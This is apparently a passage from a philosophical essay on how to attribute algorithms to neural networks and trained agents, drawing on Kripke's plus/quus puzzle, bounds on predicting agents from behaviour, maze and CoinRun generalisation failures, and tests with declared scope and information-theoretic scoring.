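A network is an easier case. The modular addition networks with 59 numbers have only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so we can test every pair. If every answer is right, we can rule out any quus-like rule that departs from addition on any of those pairs, though the answers still don't show whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza. There are 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and checking a million per second would take about three million years. Even so, the weights determine the network's answer to each one, so within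 the range of inputs that a network can receive, Kripke's problem becomes an ordinary shortage of evidence.

Outside that range, it is less clear that there is anything to find out. Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even if it could never get there, and that people are similarly disposed to give the sums of enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. A person with that brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we can't infer from this how well they play with the brain they have.

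The Sokoban network falls between the glass and the person, because researchers had to replace its output stage and strengthen its weights before it could solve the largest boards. The results are good evidence about the kernels. Whether they also show what the original network "would have done" depends on how much a network can change and still count as the same one.

### Simplicity and mechanism

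Plus is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause. Kripke did not think this difference in simplicity answered the sceptic, partly because people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses about their own past. Researchers studying a network do have to compare hypotheses, so they can ignore this objection. David Lewis similarly answered that going on to add larger numbers really is doing the same thing as before, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

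Geiger and colleagues give a more empirical reason to favour simple rules. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to generalise in ways that fit principles of compression, and that some networks gradually replace memorised answers with a general method. If training favours compact rules, a compact rule is more likely to be the one the network learned.

But the compact rule may not be the one we intended. In CoinRun, "go right" is at least as simple as "go to the coin". Agents can also learn rules like quus, which match the intended rule only under familiar conditions. Some of the maze agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained got the cheese when it was in one part of the maze and failed when it was elsewhere. Kripke called the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild", which is true for a person, but such rules are not unusual in trained agents. Simplicity is therefore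 a good guide to which rule to test first, but it doesn't replace the test.

Internal interventions also reduce the number of plausible rivals. A network that follows quus with a limit of 57 must contain something that responds differently when a number reaches 57, and we could look for it. If we find instead that the same weights process every digit, and that overwriting the carry changes the next digit by one, we have a reason to expect correct answers to sums that nobody has tried. This isn't proof, because a mechanism that has worked on every input so far may fail on longer ones, as the route signals did in the Sokoban network.

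According to *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Kripke argued that we have no non-circular way to maintain that even a machine computes a particular function with infinitely many inputs. Real machines wear out and run out of memory, so to say that one adds, we have to dismiss some of its outputs as malfunctions. But it seems that we can identify the malfunctions only if we already assume that it adds. The paper argues that the standard account of computing avoids this circularity, while *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that physical properties alone are never enough to make something follow a mathematical rule.

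We can attribute an algorithm to an agent over a finite range of inputs, with a stated error rate, without settling this dispute. The circularity matters again when a prediction fails and someone wants to call the failure a malfunction.

### What the record rules out

Kripke's sceptic accepts any rule that fits the record. If we assume that the agent is competent, the record rules out more, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much. They assume the following:

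- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The model is right about what each action leads to in the training environment.
- We can observe the situations, the actions and the resulting utility, which runs from 0 to 1.
- The agent has tried every action in every kind of situation at least occasionally.

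Now someone changes the environment by fixing a variable Z at the value z, and the agent takes this into account. In the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing else that is relevant, we can be sure that it won't choose action d* if there is another action d for which

p(z | d) · u(d, z) − [p(z | d*) · u(d*, z) + 1 − p(z | d*)] > 0.

Here p(z | d) is how often Z had the value z in training when the agent took action d, and u(d, z) is the average utility in those cases. Where Z had some other value, the formula assigns the lowest possible utility to d and the highest possible to d*. If d still scores higher, no causal model that fits the data makes d* the better choice. If d doesn't score higher, some model that fits the data makes d* at least as good as d.

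Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. It will now advise patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In training, 40 per cent of patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of them and treatment B for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment at that blood pressure.

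A's success rate after the change could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1, and B's anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A's lead over B could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data perfectly. In one, the success rates are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, while in the other they are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B.

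The new level would have to be common in training before we could predict the choice. If a share p of patients had it and the treatments worked as before, A's lead would be at least p − (0.5p + 1 − p), or 1.5p − 1, which is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. Even if A always worked at that level and B never did, p would have to be more than a half. When the level is very rare in training, the lower limit is close to −1, as it would be without any data.

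Seeing the agent in other environments can help. Suppose the change will fix both diet and blood pressure, and only 30 per cent of patients in training had both new values. With the same success rates, the lower limit on A's lead is −0.55, so we can't rule out B. If we have also watched the agent master a clinic that put everyone on the new diet, and 70 per cent of the patients there had the new blood pressure, the lower limit rises to 0.05 and we know the agent will choose A. However, Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of the agent's behaviour can rule out any action if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what.

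These results depend on strong assumptions, and relaxing those assumptions loosens the limits. In the original medical example, the lowest possible leads are −0.4 for A over B and −0.8 for B over A. If the agent's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, these become −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues a proxy that is present in at least 90 per cent of the cases where treatment succeeds, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how its proxy relates to the recorded utility, both become −1. Some trained agents may not maximise anything consistently. For example, the CoinRun agent's own estimates of future reward peaked at a wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

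A claim that an agent follows a particular algorithm often predicts one action where these limits leave several open, because it assumes a specific rule as well as competence. If that prediction succeeds, we learn something we could not have learned from the record. How much we learn depends on how many plausible rival claims predicted a different action.

### A calculator that overflows

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. If we assumed that it adds, we would predict 100,000,000. That prediction fails, but nobody concludes that the calculator doesn't add. A failed prediction can have at least three explanations, and each has further implications we can check.

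| Explanation | What else we should find |
|---|---|
| Error in execution: the agent runs the algorithm, but a step goes wrong | Mistakes are more common where the work is harder, and become rarer when we make it easier |
| Limit of scope: the algorithm holds only within a certain range | Failures begin at a boundary that we can describe without mentioning the failures |
| False attribution: the agent follows some other rule | The other rule predicts what the agent did instead, and makes correct predictions elsewhere |

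Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the rule that someone has mastered, from performance, what they do when they are tired, distracted or short of memory. Someone who makes a slip in a long sum may still be competent at addition. The distinction lets us attribute a rule to an agent that sometimes breaks it.

Kripke used systematic mistakes to attack the idea that we can infer which rule a person follows from their dispositions. Suppose Smith answers 28 to 19 + 19 and makes the same kind of mistake in every sum that requires a carry. We might say that Smith is trying to add and always forgets to carry, or that Smith correctly follows a rule that has no carrying. Both descriptions predict the same answer to every sum, so more sums won't show which is right. But they predict different responses if we ask Smith to check the answer by counting nineteen marbles and then another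 nineteen. Someone who is trying to add should notice that 28 is wrong and correct it, while someone who follows the other rule has no reason to.

Jared Warren has tried to define such mistakes without assuming what the person means. On his account, a person means plus if, in normal situations, the share of their answers that differ from the sum tends towards zero as they answer more questions. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with their thinking in general, as alcohol or exhaustion would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function could also keep giving the sum, by mistake, in normal situations. This may be a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but it matters much less for a prediction, since we need only describe the normal conditions in advance and see whether the errors disappear.

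### When an inexact algorithm explains more

Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost follows their algorithm for comparing pairs. One pair of different items puts the network into the state it normally enters for matching items, so it gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm, identical except for treating this pair as a match, would fit the network exactly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may explain more.

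One reason to prefer the simpler algorithm is that the network may be part of a larger system that treats the answer as an error and learns from it. The simpler algorithm then describes what the network is moving towards. Another reason is that simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions. Suppose the pair consists of photographs of two sisters who look alike. The exact algorithm lists them as an exception and implies nothing about anyone else. If we say instead that the network compares faces but confuses similar ones, we also predict mistakes with other lookalikes, and fewer mistakes with sharper photographs.

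They add that unless we attribute the simpler algorithm to the network, we can't say that it misrepresents the two items as the same. If we always chose the algorithm that fits its behaviour exactly, every mistake would count as correct under some more complicated rule. Smith's sums raise the same difficulty for dispositions.

### Explanations and excuses

One way to avoid calling every failure a performance error is to declare the scope beforehand, as the prediction test already requires. We also have to describe the scope in terms that don't depend on the results. For the calculator, it could be "sums of up to eight digits". This implies that 60,000,000 + 30,000,000 will work and 60,000,000 + 50,000,000 will not, and we can check both. We couldn't predict either result from "sums that the calculator gets right".

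A claim's scope can also be so narrow that it hardly goes beyond the behaviour already observed. Someone who says that the mouse goes to the cheese, but limits the claim to cases where the cheese is in the top-right corner, protects it from failure by making it agree with the corner rule in every case it covers.

A second safeguard is to require that the errors be predictable. Repeating a failed test can reveal a slip in a person, but a network with no random element will make the same mistake every time, so it is better to vary the difficulty. Strengthening the fading route signal let the Sokoban network solve longer corridors, so its earlier failures there supported the claim that it builds routes square by square. The failures would not have supported that claim if the researchers had only said that large boards were too hard.

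Another part of the agent can also explain a failed prediction. Weakening the caution in Leela's late layers recovered most of the winning moves it had found and then rejected. This test is much better than simply asserting that something interfered with its look-ahead.

Finally, we should keep a clause added after a failure only if it improves predictions in new cases. In the twenty-maze example, three exceptions suggested the rule "go to the corner unless the goal is close". Suppose we build new mazes, ten of which have the goal close to the junction. The old rule gives the corner a probability of 0.9 in every new maze, while the new rule gives the goal a probability of 0.9 in those ten. Each of the ten mazes in which the agent goes to the goal favours the new rule by about 3.17 bits, and each in which it goes to the corner favours the old rule by the same amount.

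If the agent goes to the goal in seven of the ten, the clause gains about 12.7 bits. If it does so in only one, the clause loses about 25.4. We might also subtract a penalty for the extra complexity. If we chose the clause from eleven features of the maze with sixteen possible cut-off points each, specifying it takes log₂(11 × 16), or about 7.5 bits. Seven goal turns out of ten would gain more than this penalty, but six would gain only 6.3 bits, which is less. We could set the penalty in other ways, but setting it before the test matters most.

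Changing a rule after a failed prediction is a normal part of research, as with the successive rules for CoinRun and the allowance for walking speed in the stilts experiment. The change is an excuse only if nobody is prepared to test the new rule.

### Is the criterion too strict?

Some attributions are meant only for familiar conditions. The manager of a warehouse whose layout never changes may say that a robot "takes the shortest route to the shelf" and use this claim every day to predict where the robot will be. The claim seems to count as uninformative under the prediction criterion unless it also holds in a rearranged warehouse, which the manager doesn't care about. This objection gets some support from Geiger and colleagues' own view that good explanations suit the aims and background knowledge of the people who use them.

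Conditions often change, but a manager may have good reason to think that they won't. If the manager claims only that the robot's routes in this warehouse are the shortest ones, ordinary new samples are enough to test the claim, and it can be very useful. It doesn't establish that the robot works out routes, because a robot that had memorised a route to every shelf would behave the same way.

If the manager means that the robot works out routes, we can test this without rearranging the warehouse. We could overwrite the robot's internal record of where a shelf is and see whether it takes the shortest route to the false location. This would meet the criterion, which requires a new kind of change but allows that change to be inside the agent.

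The objection succeeds if "informative" means useful for any prediction at all, because a summary of familiar behaviour can be informative in that sense, and the criterion is then too strict. The criterion should apply only to information about which of several algorithms the agent follows, when those algorithms predict the same behaviour under familiar conditions. It would also be too strict to require success under every possible change. Geiger and colleagues note that it is easy to find adversarial examples, inputs on which a model fails although it did well on a benchmark. Few attributions would pass if they were tested on the worst case that could be found, which is another reason to judge them within a declared scope.

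### Who chooses the changes?

The other objection, that the choice of perturbations can strongly influence the verdict even if nobody cheats, is harder to answer. Suppose a maze agent goes to the old corner in 95 per cent of mazes where the goal is far from the junction, and in 30 per cent of mazes where it is close. If the corner rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to the corner, it gains an average of 0.69 bits over a coin flip in each far maze and loses 1.37 bits in each close one. The rule therefore passes if fewer than about a third of the test mazes have a close goal and fails if more do, so two careful researchers who chose different mixes of mazes could reach opposite verdicts about the same agent.

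Even when test cases are chosen at random, someone has to decide which cases to choose from, and that decision can make the test easier or harder. Letting a sceptic pick the cases after the claim's supporters have fixed the rule and its scope prevents supporters from picking easy ones, but the sceptic can pick mostly hard ones. There is less choice when the test compares two named rules, because only cases where the rules disagree are relevant. Even then, the agent may follow one rule in some of those cases and the other in the rest.

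The most effective reply is to report the gain for each kind of change separately. The two researchers would then agree that the corner rule predicts well when the goal is far away and badly when it is close. Apart from sampling error, neither result depends on how many mazes of each kind they built. They would disagree only about how to combine the results into one score, which depends on which mazes they expect the agent to face. The objection therefore undermines the unqualified claim that an agent "follows the corner rule", but not the separate predictions.
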